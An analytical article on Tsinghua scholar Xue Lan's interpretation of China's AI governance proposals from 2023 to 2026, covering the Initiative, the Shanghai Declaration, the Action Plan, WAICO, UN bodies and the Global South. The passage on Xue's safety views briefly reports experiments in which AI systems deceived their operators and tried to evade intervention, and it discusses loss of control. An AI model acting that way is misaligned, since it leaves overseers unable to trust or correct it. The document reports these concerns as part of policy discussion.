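# Xue Lan on China's Proposals for Global AI Governance, 2023 to 2026

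## Who Xue Lan is and what he is interpreting

Xue Lan (薛澜; Xue is the family name) is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He chairs the national expert committee that advises the Chinese government on governing artificial intelligence (AI), and he often explains Chinese AI policy to audiences at home and abroad. Between October 2023 and July 2026, China put forward four proposals on how the world should govern AI: a statement of principles, a conference declaration, an action plan and finally a new intergovernmental organisation. Such diplomatic texts leave much open, including how the proposals fit with the work of the United Nations. Xue is well placed to interpret them, and his essays, interviews and speeches offer one reading.

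### Career and posts

According to *薛 澜*, his official Tsinghua University biography, Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University as an assistant professor, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. Between 2000 and 2018 he rose from associate dean to dean of its School of Public Policy and Management. His fields are science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance, so he approaches AI through the study of institutions rather than computer science, and his arguments reflect this. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) compares today's language models to the engines of the first cars. He argues that the engine alone changed little, and that the car remade society only after roads, petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic law had developed around it.

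He is now dean of both Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's master's programme for an international student body, and the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), the university's research centre on AI regulation and diplomacy. Fudan University's biography *Xue Lan* (2026), dated 16 July 2026, lists both titles and his chairmanship of the national committee. *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Global AI governance: current state and opportunities"), an essay dated 8 October 2026 (Xue, 2026), still lists him as dean of Schwarzman College in its byline. English translations of his titles vary between "dean" and "director", or "chair" and "director", but refer to the same posts.

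The committee, whose full name is the National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance, advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Zhang's *Privacy vs social good* in the South China Morning Post. Xue's Tsinghua biography also lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. *Premier calls for insightful and targeted suggestions from top advisers* (Hu, 2016) describes the counsellors' office as a think tank of the central government and reports that Premier Li Keqiang, at a ceremony, asked new counsellors to research major issues and suggest improvements to policymaking. Li had already consulted Xue and others in January 2014 on the draft of the government's annual work report. According to Tsinghua University's *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014), Xue advised strengthening social regulation, improving market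 conditions for innovation, and reforming pay in education and medicine.

Xue has served on two UN bodies, but neither is one of the UN's new institutions for AI. He sits on the Committee of Experts on Public Administration, a group of 24 specialists in how governments run themselves. Tsinghua University dates his first appointment to July 2021. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Appointment of 24 members to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration* (2025) sets his current term at August 2025 to July 2029 and specifies that members serve "in their personal capacity", so he does not represent China there. UN News (2022) announced that the Secretary-General had also appointed him to the first Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, for 2022 and 2023. The forum lists him on a page that also names the host country's representative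 for 2025, which suggests that he stayed beyond the first term, but the introduction to his 2026 speech mentions only the public administration committee.

All this makes him an adviser. He does not announce policy, and in their biographies of him, neither Tsinghua nor the UN credits him with drafting any of the four proposals. The authoritative source for what China has formally proposed is the published text or the leader who presented it.

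As an adviser, Xue is still not an outsider, and he is unlikely to attack a Chinese proposal in public. In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, he praised the "vision and foresight" of Xi Jinping's approach and said there was little reason at present to expect more from the United States. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter of translated Chinese commentary, published the interview in English. His commentary is more informative for what he emphasizes and what he asks for next. The October essay opens its discussion of Chinese policy with praise for its "major strategic significance" (重大战略意义), and its last third covers priorities, unsolved design problems and specific tasks.

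### The four proposals in order

- 18 October 2023: Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative).
- 4 July 2024: the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, issued the Shanghai Declaration.
- 26 July 2025: the same conference published the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan).
- 16 July 2026: governments signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai with 29 founding members.

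Premier Li Qiang had proposed WAICO at the conference on 26 July 2025, TechNode (2025) reported, the same day the Action Plan came out. Accounts of the founding differ slightly. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026) puts the signing one day before the conference opened on 17 July, while Caixin Global (2026) treats the launch as part of the conference.

WAIC began as a technology showcase. Since 2024 it has run alongside a diplomatic gathering, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. This explains why declarations keep coming out of a trade exhibition. China also kept using its earlier documents after issuing later ones. In November 2025 the Government of China submitted the text of the 2023 Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology in *Contribution by China* (2025).

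The AI Initiative of 2023 is easily confused with the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi put forward in September 2025 and which concerns world governance in general. Xue uses both. When he told People's Daily in July 2026 that the last principle of the "Global Governance Initiative" was a commitment to real results, he meant the 2025 text.

### The other forums

Xue compares the Chinese proposals with several other efforts to govern AI and bases much of his argument on what he thinks those efforts lack.

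The United Nations' work on AI governance starts from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that member states adopted at the Summit of the Future in 2024. The compact is an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* notes. One of the two institutions that followed, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is meant to give governments a common scientific account of the technology. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 for three years, from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Xue is not a member. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing,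 according to Newpages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* (2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement, where governments and other interested parties discuss the issues. It first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, ten days before the WAICO signing. Tsinghua University's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026) reports that Xue spoke at a preparatory consultation.

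He supports both bodies. In a People's Daily conversation with two other scholars, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, he called for firm support for the UN as the "main channel" and for the panel and the dialogue by name. By October 2026 he was blunter about the UN's limits, writing that it is good at hearing all sides and building consensus but lacks the resources and the ability to put decisions into practice. He also doubted that its strict procedures could keep up with the technology. These positions are compatible because he wants the UN to confer legitimacy and something else to do more of the practical work.

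The AI summits are a separate series, which different governments host outside the UN. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative. China and the United States both signed its declaration, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction risk from AI. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. By Xue's count, 89 countries and two international organisations signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but he thinks the four summits are still only a place to talk.

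His sharpest complaint concerns the international network of AI safety institutes. These institutes are mostly government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and develop testing methods. They exchange information through the network, which does not include China. In the October essay, Xue calls the network's attitude "non-inclusive" (非包容) and notes that India is now preparing a separate safety network for the Global South, the developing and emerging countries. He says that, as a result, each country has its own tests and thresholds, and nobody can check one country's findings about a model against another's. As a remedy, he favours mutual recognition of safety evaluations, under which countries would accept each other's test results.

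Xue has a stake in this dispute. MIRI names him among the leaders of CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. That role gives him direct knowledge of the problem and a reason to want China included. His essay does not address the obvious worry that testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons involves knowledge a government may not want to share with a rival. He tends to attribute such worries to an overly broad idea of national security.

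The US and Chinese presidents also agreed in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, and Xue expects its first topic to be a channel for notifying each other of risks from the most advanced models. In his rough division of labour, the UN would concentrate on capacity building, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. Standards bodies and research institutes would handle testing, and the great powers and small groups would handle the most sensitive matters. Xue acknowledges that this leaves open how the UN would come to recognise a testing standard written elsewhere, and how a bargain between two powers would become a rule for everyone. He writes that without an answer the layers will only make the fragmentation worse, but he does not offer one.

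### How far the record is his own voice

Xue has a large record in two languages, and the pieces differ in how much of the wording is his. His signed essays are the most reliable, since he answers for the whole argument, but even these need some care. The October essay appeared through a Shandong broadcaster's news service, with a staff reporter credited at the end. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) appeared on the theory page of People's Daily, where the party sets out doctrine. Readers can't tell which of its sentences are Xue's and which are by his co-author Chen Ying, who works at a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought.

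The People's Daily interview of July 2026 presents a different hazard because the interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, asks leading questions. At one point Yang credits Xue with having "just said" that China's conduct reflects the Communist Party's deep concern for humanity. In his previous answer, Xue had spoken of China's sense of responsibility as a major country and had not mentioned the party. Claims made in the questions should therefore be attributed to the newspaper rather than to Xue. He sometimes rejects a question's premise. When Yang suggested that developing countries could contribute little to further technological advances, he replied "Not necessarily" and talked about the scope for invention in using AI.

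Most foreign readers read Xue in translation. Pekingnology reports that he "reviewed and revised" its English text of his 2026 speech on AI in society, so that wording can be treated as his own, but the speech is mainly about domestic adoption and barely touches the four proposals. Pekingnology reports no such review for the July interview. Nor does his review of the speech guarantee the accuracy of the editors' introduction, which places his appearance at a Capitol Hill meeting on AI risk in May 2026, whereas Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) gives 30 April. Tracking People's Daily prints the Chinese beside its unofficial English, so readers can check the translation. But its opening remark that all three scholars see little room for a grand bargain among the great powers is an inference. In his answers,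 Xue goes no further than saying that rivalry has weakened trust and left cooperation without a foundation.

Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*, a transcript of a live conversation in Dalian in 2026, records Xue's unscripted speech. Its subject is the idea most closely tied to his name, that governments should regulate a fast-moving technology in quick, adjustable steps instead of waiting for one complete law. Press quotations are weaker evidence because a reporter picks a sentence or two, often paraphrases the rest, and usually omits the question.

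News items from I-AIIG can establish that Xue attended an event and roughly what he talked about, but they are weak evidence of his exact position. The institute, which he heads, publishes them in the third person and in the tone of an announcement. For example, Tsinghua University's *Forum on “Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its own forum as "grandly held". The item on the Capitol Hill meeting attributes a "joint warning" about existential risk to a group of American and Chinese scholars rather than to Xue individually.

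The most likely mistake is to credit Xue with the words of Liang Zheng, vice dean of I-AIIG and a professor at the school Xue used to lead, who comments on the same Chinese documents for the same kinds of outlet. *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang 2025), a column for the state news agency Xinhua, is a full-length defence of the Action Plan, and none of it is Xue's. The Tsinghua University page for the institute lists press features that quote the two men side by side. A remark that a newspaper credits only to "a Tsinghua expert on AI governance" could be from either man.

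## The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 Shanghai Declaration

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Few of these countries build advanced AI models, and much of the Initiative concerns relations between countries that supply AI and countries that receive it. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) gave the official explanation on the day of the speech.

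### What China proposed in 2023

The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has a short preamble and eleven recommendations. It sets no deadlines and creates no organization. The preamble asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase can cover anything from faulty software to political stability.

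Sovereignty comes second on the list. China calls on anyone who provides AI products abroad to obey the laws of the receiving country, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Two American critics, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that such language mirrors China's domestic controls and poses a commercial threat. One Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and to reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information, which in practice keeps out material the Communist Party finds inconvenient. If other countries copied these rules, Chinese models would already comply, while American companies would have to censor their products, build separate versions or stay out of those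 markets. But China does not ask anyone in the Initiative to copy its content rules, and exporters have to obey local law with or without the Initiative. At most, it gives diplomatic cover to governments that already want such controls.

The fourth recommendation is that every country, large or small and whatever its social system, should be equally free to build and use AI. China calls for making the technology available on open-source terms. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, as well as disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States, but American limits on selling advanced chips to China fit the description.

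The Initiative asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military uses of AI. It also proposes a system for testing AI according to how dangerous it is, with stricter management for riskier uses. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and trace, and that AI should always remain under human control. The same recommendation calls for agile governance, Xue's favoured approach. The phrase was already in official use by 2019, when the national expert committee he now chairs included it among eight principles for responsible AI, according to *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), a 2024 consultation draft by staff at I-AIIG and the technology company Alibaba. This shared vocabulary doesn't establish that Xue wrote any of the Initiative.

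The last recommendation is to give developing countries more representation and help them close the gap in their abilities. It also supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. China did not specify the institution's powers or membership.

### What the Shanghai Declaration added

The July 2024 Declaration is worded as a joint commitment, with phrases such as "we agree" and "we resolve". But the official English version, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), lists no signatories, so readers cannot tell which governments or organisations made its commitments.

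The Declaration's five parts cover development, safety, the governance system, public participation and social well-being. The development part is the longest and has the most new material. It promises to monitor and soften AI's effect on jobs, supports the "free and orderly" flow of data, and calls for AI infrastructure to be distributed fairly. It also gives priority to manufacturing, logistics and mining in spreading AI through industry. The safety part adds a commitment to make countries' data protection policies work together, and the governance part adds the sharing of practices for testing and certifying AI. The public participation part, which has almost no counterpart in the Initiative, promises public consultation and social surveys so that ordinary people have some say in decisions about AI. The last part mainly lists good uses of AI, from energy management to care for the elderly.

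The Declaration omits some of the Initiative's sharper language. It has no passage on military AI and does not condemn exclusive groups or coercive measures, containing only a promise to "avoid technical barriers". It supports the UN as the "main channel" and a governance mechanism "of a global scope", but does not repeat the Initiative's call for talks on a new institution under the UN. The softer wording probably made the text easier for foreign participants to accept.

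Xue spoke at the same 2024 conference, where he cited the figure that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This fits the Declaration's enthusiasm for AI in sustainable development, but it isn't a comment on the Declaration itself. The figure also doesn't measure how much AI would help with each target, or whether it would make others harder to reach. Xue's later work doesn't discuss the Declaration either. His August 2026 article with Chen listed China's contributions since 2023, including the Initiative, a UN resolution on capacity building and the 2025 Action Plan, but not the Declaration. Xue offers no real interpretation of the Declaration, unlike the other three proposals.

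### Why the Initiative is hard to carry out

Xue discussed the Initiative most directly more than two years after its launch, in the People's Daily conversation with Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan University. The conversation was published between March and the end of June 2026, since Tracking People's Daily covered it alongside an article from the same day's paper on a law passed in March and due to take effect on 1 July.

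Asked what stood in the way of the Initiative, Xue named three obstacles. First, countries do not agree on what the risks are, which red lines AI development should not cross, or how to balance innovation against prevention. Second, the technology moves faster than the rules, so governments are always "chasing" it. He gave generative AI and AI in robots as examples. Third, too many overlapping mechanisms leave countries in a "maze of rules".

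The first two obstacles expose a weakness in the Initiative that Xue does not discuss. The Initiative calls for "consensus-based decision-making" and a "gradual approach", with full respect for differences between countries' policies. This process is slow for a technology that changes quickly, and it includes no method for settling disagreements over red lines. Xue usually proposes agile governance to address the speed problem, but it works best for a single government. A national regulator can issue an imperfect rule and correct it a year later, but a rule that needs the consent of many states is hard to adopt and even harder to revise.

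The first of Xue's four principles for doing better is to prioritize human well-being, which repeats the Initiative almost word for word. The second is equal dialogue, so that a few technologically strong countries do not decide the rules alone. The third is practical action to spread the benefits of AI, chiefly through capacity building. The fourth and most concrete is to treat AI safety as a global public good, one that benefits everyone and that no country can adequately supply alone. Countries would develop safety technology together, write common standards and set up ways to coordinate in an emergency. The Initiative calls for cooperation and shared standards in general terms, but it has no emergency mechanism.

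Xue compares AI governance with climate governance. Governments reached agreement on climate, he says, when relations between countries were fairly good. AI took off as geopolitical tension was rising, and the countries that would have to lead on governing it were "competitors" from the start rather than "cooperators". He blames "a few countries" for weakening the trust that cooperation needs by cutting technological ties and building "small yard, high fences", meaning tight controls around a limited set of sensitive technologies.

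His two colleagues drew different contrasts with climate. Tang said that trade and climate involve things people can observe and control, while algorithms and data give regulators no clear "governance anchor point". Song pointed out that climate change hurts every country, whereas some governments still feel little effect from AI and see no urgent reason to take part. If they are right, even great powers on friendly terms would struggle to govern AI together. In a July interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology, Xue answered a similar question without mentioning rivalry. He said AI was hard to govern because its development was uncertain and extremely fast.

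Rivalry does not rule out agreement either. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons because each feared what would happen without those limits. Xue seems to accept this logic when he discusses remedies. In the October essay, he writes that agreements reached first by the great powers have often become the foundation of global governance. The climate comparison therefore explains why cooperation on AI started badly, but it is a poor reason to expect that cooperation to fail.

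### Xue's case on safety, in Beijing and Washington

Xue's concern about extreme risks predates these interviews. The I-AIIG and Alibaba draft names him, with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as a co-author of the 2024 *Science* paper "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress". MIRI also lists him among Chinese scientists who have voiced concern about AI's deadly potential.

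In the July interview he sorted the risks into three classes. People may misuse AI, deliberately or otherwise. Humans may lose control of it, which he called "the most concerning" possibility. And AI may disrupt society as a whole, for example through its effects on work. He thinks the first two have already begun to appear, while the third is only starting because most of society has not yet adopted AI on a large scale. The draft from his institute, of which Xue was not an author, accepted that loss of control was a serious danger but concluded that failing to develop was the greatest risk.

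Xue accepts calling AI a "partner", but when the interviewer suggested that a partner might count as an agent in its own right, he answered that humanity "must retain ultimate control". He would also never delegate value judgements to a machine. He particularly worries about a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it might become, and he said this stage "must be avoided".

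Xue is much less clear about how to avoid it. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, he described the danger of self-improvement but did not say yes or no. He did not propose a test for when a company was getting close, or say who would have the authority to stop it. The August article he wrote with Chen adds some evidence for the worry. AI systems in experiments have deceived their operators and tried to evade intervention, though Xue and Chen note that this has happened mainly in simulations. By October Xue had a more specific list of shared concerns, including AI-assisted design of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control. These are plausible subjects for red lines, but he has not yet said where the lines should be.

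He made a similar case to Americans on 30 April 2026, at the Capitol Hill meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Wong and Fedasiuk report that the two Chinese experts joined by video. Sanders asked whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that the efforts so far were "not enough and not very effective", according to the transcript that Tsinghua University published. He gave three reasons: uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics.

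These are close to the explanations he gave in People's Daily, although in Washington he put rivalry last and blamed no one, whereas for Chinese readers he had begun with it and blamed countries that cut technological ties. He told Sanders that the idea of a US-China race was "inaccurate", because the real contest was between companies around the world and new ones could overtake today's leaders. That is hard to reconcile with his description of the leading countries as "competitors", although he could reply that governments made the contest national when it did not have to be.

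Xue's remedies hardly changed. He proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, as he had in his fourth principle for People's Daily. He also suggested that they help poorer countries gain access to AI. But in the exchange with Sanders he named none of China's four proposals, and his argument for cooperation on safety did not depend on the Initiative. He mentioned the AI summits and the UN's scientific panel and dialogue. When asked about China, he described its domestic regulation, including safety commitments that Chinese companies signed at WAIC in 2025. Wong and Fedasiuk describe the Chinese speakers as "touting China's contributions", which is partly fair. Xue presented Chinese regulation favourably, but he added that the system "still has weaknesses and problems", and he did not promote the Initiative.

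### Security as a pretext

In China, Xue goes further and accuses some countries of using security to justify blocking access to technology. In the October essay he writes that technologically leading countries treat winning the AI competition as essential to their dominance and "so-called national security" (所谓"国家安全"). He says they deregulate and invest at home, while abroad they restrict exports and capital and sell whole packages of AI technology to tie other countries to an exclusive alliance. He does not name the United States in this passage, but the policies are recognisably American. He argues that this is more than a disagreement about governance, because these countries use the language of governance to present a technological blockade. He criticises the European Union more mildly for postponing its obligations on high-risk AI systems to the end of 2027, and concludes that most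 economies retreat from regulation when it threatens their competitiveness.

He argues that China, by contrast, is filling a gap as others offer less safety governance. He cites China's long-standing calls for risk warnings, emergency response and human control. But those are mostly positions, and elsewhere in the same essay he says the world lacks working tools, such as compatible tests. China's calls cannot fill that gap until they produce results that other countries can use.

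The charge about security also follows the official line closely. In July, Xi had called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Critics answer that China has an obvious interest in saying so. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, an Australian commentary, calls Xi's line a "rather brazen effort" to target US restrictions on China's access to AI technology. It adds that Beijing itself treats trade, data and rare earths as security matters.

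The reply about interests is correct but incomplete. If governments accepted the Initiative's wording on exclusive groups and coercive measures, US chip controls would be much harder to defend. On the day of the launch, *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, contrasted the Initiative with American "restrictions and blockade". Xue also describes self-interest, even if he means it as praise, when his own essay calls China's offer a matter of "strategic timing" (战略时机选择), made when other countries were supplying less safety governance and demand for shared development was greatest.

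Xue's criticism may benefit China, but he is right that the American policy has a competitive purpose, and even his opponents give him some support. Wong and Fedasiuk call export controls "tools designed to slow down Chinese AI development", and their case for a more active US role rests largely on market share. They also accuse China of locking in customers by exporting complete packages of AI technology, the same accusation Xue makes against the United States.

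The security concern could still be valid even if the restrictions have a competitive purpose, and Xue's own account of the risks supports it. He warns that frontier models such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, can find large numbers of cybersecurity flaws on their own, and he calls the shortage of shared safety tools a matter of survival. If he is right, a government has good reason to care which rivals obtain the chips needed to train such models. Xue offers no way to tell a justified restriction from an excessive one, and his essay does not discuss China's own export controls. His objection would be stronger if he said which restrictions he would accept from a country that shared his fears.

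## The 2025 Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, whose aims include selling far more American AI to allies. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University, Yao (2026) sums up the plan under three headings: faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. On 26 July, at WAIC in Shanghai, China's foreign ministry released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, as the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported. Beijing addressed its plan to "all parties" and returned several times to the needs of developing countries. But both governments want other countries to use their technology, and much of Xue's argument about the Global South depends on how different the two offers are.

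### What the 13 points ask for

The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs can be grouped by subject as follows.

| Subject | Points | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use of AI | 1, 3, 9 | Use AI in industry, farming, health care and schools, with governments going first and regularly checking their own systems |
| Infrastructure and energy | 4, 7 | Build clean power, networks and data centres; agree standards for computing power and for energy and water use |
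| Data | 6 | Let data flow lawfully and freely; create shared datasets; explore a global platform for sharing data |
| Open-source sharing | 2, 5 | Build open-source communities across borders, share technical documents and reduce technology barriers |
| Standards | 8 | Hold more talks between national standards bodies and support the international ones |
| Safety testing | 10 | Manage AI by level of risk, test it, share information on threats and prepare for emergencies |
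| Capacity building | 12 | Set up joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and platforms for mutual recognition of safety evaluations |
| The UN and other forums | 11, 13 | Support the UN's scientific panel and dialogue; bring companies and think tanks into the discussion |

All 13 points are exhortations. Nearly every request begins with "we need to", "we encourage" or "we support", and the text has no deadlines, budgets or signatories, so nobody could later show that a government had broken it. Liang, Xue's vice dean, wrote of "13 concrete actions" that reflect a broad international consensus. In Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a vice dean of the same institute describes the plan as a move beyond broad principles towards practical cooperation. That description fits the plan's subjects, since a joint laboratory is more tangible than a principle of fairness,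 but the plan doesn't require any country to build one.

Two of the requests can be checked. China asked for support in setting up the UN panel and dialogue, and the General Assembly established both a month later. In point 12, China encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing ones. China is one of those leading countries, so this is the closest the plan comes to a promise about China's own conduct. China made its first large numerical pledge a year later. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), China announced at WAIC in July 2026 that it would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 places a year for well over a hundred countries, or fewer than ten per country. The Center also reports that China's economic planning agency released a follow-up plan on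 AI cooperation at the conference.

The plan lists mutual recognition of safety evaluations, Xue's preferred remedy for incompatible tests, under capacity building rather than safety. This makes it look like help from advanced countries to less advanced ones, whereas Xue wants it mainly between the leading countries, which is harder because they are rivals. The plan also limits its support for the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" technology. The plan does not say who decides what is sensitive, and the United States could defend its chip controls on the same grounds.

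Xue came closest to commenting on the text in his 2026 conversation in People's Daily. The newspaper asked him how to achieve an "inclusive and fair multilateral global digital governance system", a phrase that also appears in point 11. His answer, in the translation by Tracking People's Daily, closely followed points 10 to 12. He called for supporting the UN's two new bodies, building a system for testing AI risks through international cooperation, improving data protection and helping the Global South build capacity. He added little about who should carry out or pay for these measures.

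### "Security zones" for rivals

On 27 July 2025, the day after the plan came out, Xue launched his institute's report *From Consensus to Action: Building an Inclusive and Equitable Global AI Governance Framework* at WAIC. According to Tsinghua University's announcement, the researchers found that global AI governance was shifting from theory to practical action, but that consensus was fragile, enforcement weak and execution uneven. They recommended putting human-centred values into AI, adopting agile governance, building more inclusive international networks and creating "security zones" for cooperation among major countries.

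The announcement does not define "security zones" or mention the Action Plan. The report was launched one day after the plan and was probably finished before it, so its findings are best read as a judgement on earlier efforts. They still describe the plan's weaknesses well, because the plan has no means of enforcement and assigns no tasks.

The phrase most likely means a set of subjects that rivals agree to keep out of their rivalry. Four months later the institute, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, made a similar proposal in more detail in *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025). The paper recommends finding "anchors" for cooperation amid competition, such as AI safety, basic science and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Governments would hold regular talks on these subjects and separate competition they can control from essential cooperation. The US-China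 channel for warnings about advanced models, which Xue expects to come first in the new government dialogue, would be a zone of this kind. In the October essay he calls the channel technical and non-political, and says it could build the most basic strategic trust.

That may be optimistic. A country that warns others its model can break into computer systems also reveals to rivals what the model can do, so each side would have a reason to say as little as possible. The idea works best for information that a country loses little by sharing, such as methods for detecting deception by AI systems.

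The November report is also harsher about declarations than Xue usually is in his own name. It blames "a flood of non-binding consensus statements" for "an illusion of action". The report does not apply this criticism to the Action Plan, which it cites elsewhere as an example of China combining development with governance. But the plan is also non-binding, and it differs from those statements only in whatever China has done since.

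### Xue's case for the Global South

Xue starts from the fact that a few countries and companies hold most of the world's computing power, data, models and skilled people. He writes in the October essay that the Global South lacks its own technological base and is "structurally absent" (结构性缺位) from governance. According to World Bank figures cited in a July 2026 discussion in People's Daily Overseas Edition, high-income countries attract 91% of venture capital for AI, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity.

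In the same discussion, Xiao Qian, a vice dean of Xue's institute, gave the fullest account of how this gap arose. Rich countries built up capital, education, research and industry over a long period, then used them to gain an advantage in AI. Many poorer countries have weak infrastructure and little money, and their trained people leave. Xiao added that earlier digital aid mainly had to get people connected, whereas AI aid has to enable them to create something of value. Xue's policy advice fits this account. In the People's Daily conversation, he said that if the technological gap widens, "the governance divide will only deepen", and he called for technical assistance and knowledge sharing.

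Xue also considers the gap partly cultural. The leading models are trained mostly on text in English and a few other languages. In the October essay he argues that the languages and values of the Global South are therefore "being defined" (被定义) by others, as well as going unheard. He regards the growing demand for "sovereign AI", systems a country controls itself, as a defence against technological colonialism. He expects a new "great divergence" between nations if the gaps in resources, skills and culture reinforce one another.

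He thought countries disadvantaged by that gap could still do a great deal with AI. In the July interview that Pekingnology translated, he said that perhaps only China and the United States can now afford to build the largest models. But he described AI development as having two stages, advancing the technology and then applying it across industries, and said that every country has uses for AI and can invent new ones.

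Cui Shoujun of Renmin University identified a limit to this in the Overseas Edition discussion. He said that a country without its own team that has trained a large model cannot judge in negotiations what a technical standard would mean, and has to accept other people's definitions. This is a serious problem for Xue, who wants all countries to take an equal part in making the rules. An Ethiopian company could build an excellent farming service on a foreign model, but its government might still be unable to assess a proposed test for that model.

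Finally, China gains as well. Xue said in the July interview that Chinese companies can install AI systems and build infrastructure abroad, and that they will grow if they do so on market terms. He added that local partners may develop new applications in the process, which Chinese companies can then use at home. Aid that also benefits the giver is more likely to last. But Xue did not say who would own those applications or whether the local inventors would share in the profits. When asked about a related complaint, that AI companies profit from ordinary people's data, he replied that data is not used up like oil, though he agreed that the wealth from AI should not go only to the companies behind it.

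### The World AI Capacity Index

A year after launching the 2025 report, Xue presented the World AI Capacity Index, an attempt to measure the gap. He introduced the consultation draft at his institute's WAIC forum on 18 July 2026, according to *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG. The draft defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. It covers 92 countries and combines data from several sources under six headings. Three concern development (creating knowledge, spreading technology and generating value) and three concern governance (strategy, regulation and the ability to learn and adapt).

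The researchers' main finding is that AI development is outpacing governance in many countries. They also found that overall capacity varies greatly, and that regulatory institutions and participation in international standards are unevenly spread. They recommend making national rules more compatible and sharing capacity more widely.

Including governance improves on counting chips and research papers, because a country may have plenty of both and no competent regulator. But saying that development is "ahead" of governance requires the researchers to put two unlike things on one scale, and the result depends on how they weight them. The announcement gives no weights, indicators or country rankings. The heading on learning and adapting also builds in Xue's preference for agile governance, so a country that regulates slowly but well might score badly. The index covers 92 countries, fewer than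 half of the UN's members. If the missing countries are those with the poorest statistics, it leaves out many of the places that most need help.

Tsinghua University's I-AIIG programme for the forum, *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), lists Huawei as co-organiser. Huawei has a commercial interest because it sells AI equipment abroad. This doesn't show that Huawei influenced the index, but it is a good reason to publish the index's data and weights.

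The finding about governance did not persuade Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia who took part in the discussion Xue chaired that day. Chen (2026) reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that Enkhbayar said governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to join the AI economy. Xue called for more compatible national systems and more cooperation between North and South. His index would count Mongolia's lack of early regulation as a gap, though Enkhbayar might think it sensible to regulate later.

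### Do Chinese exports create dependence too?

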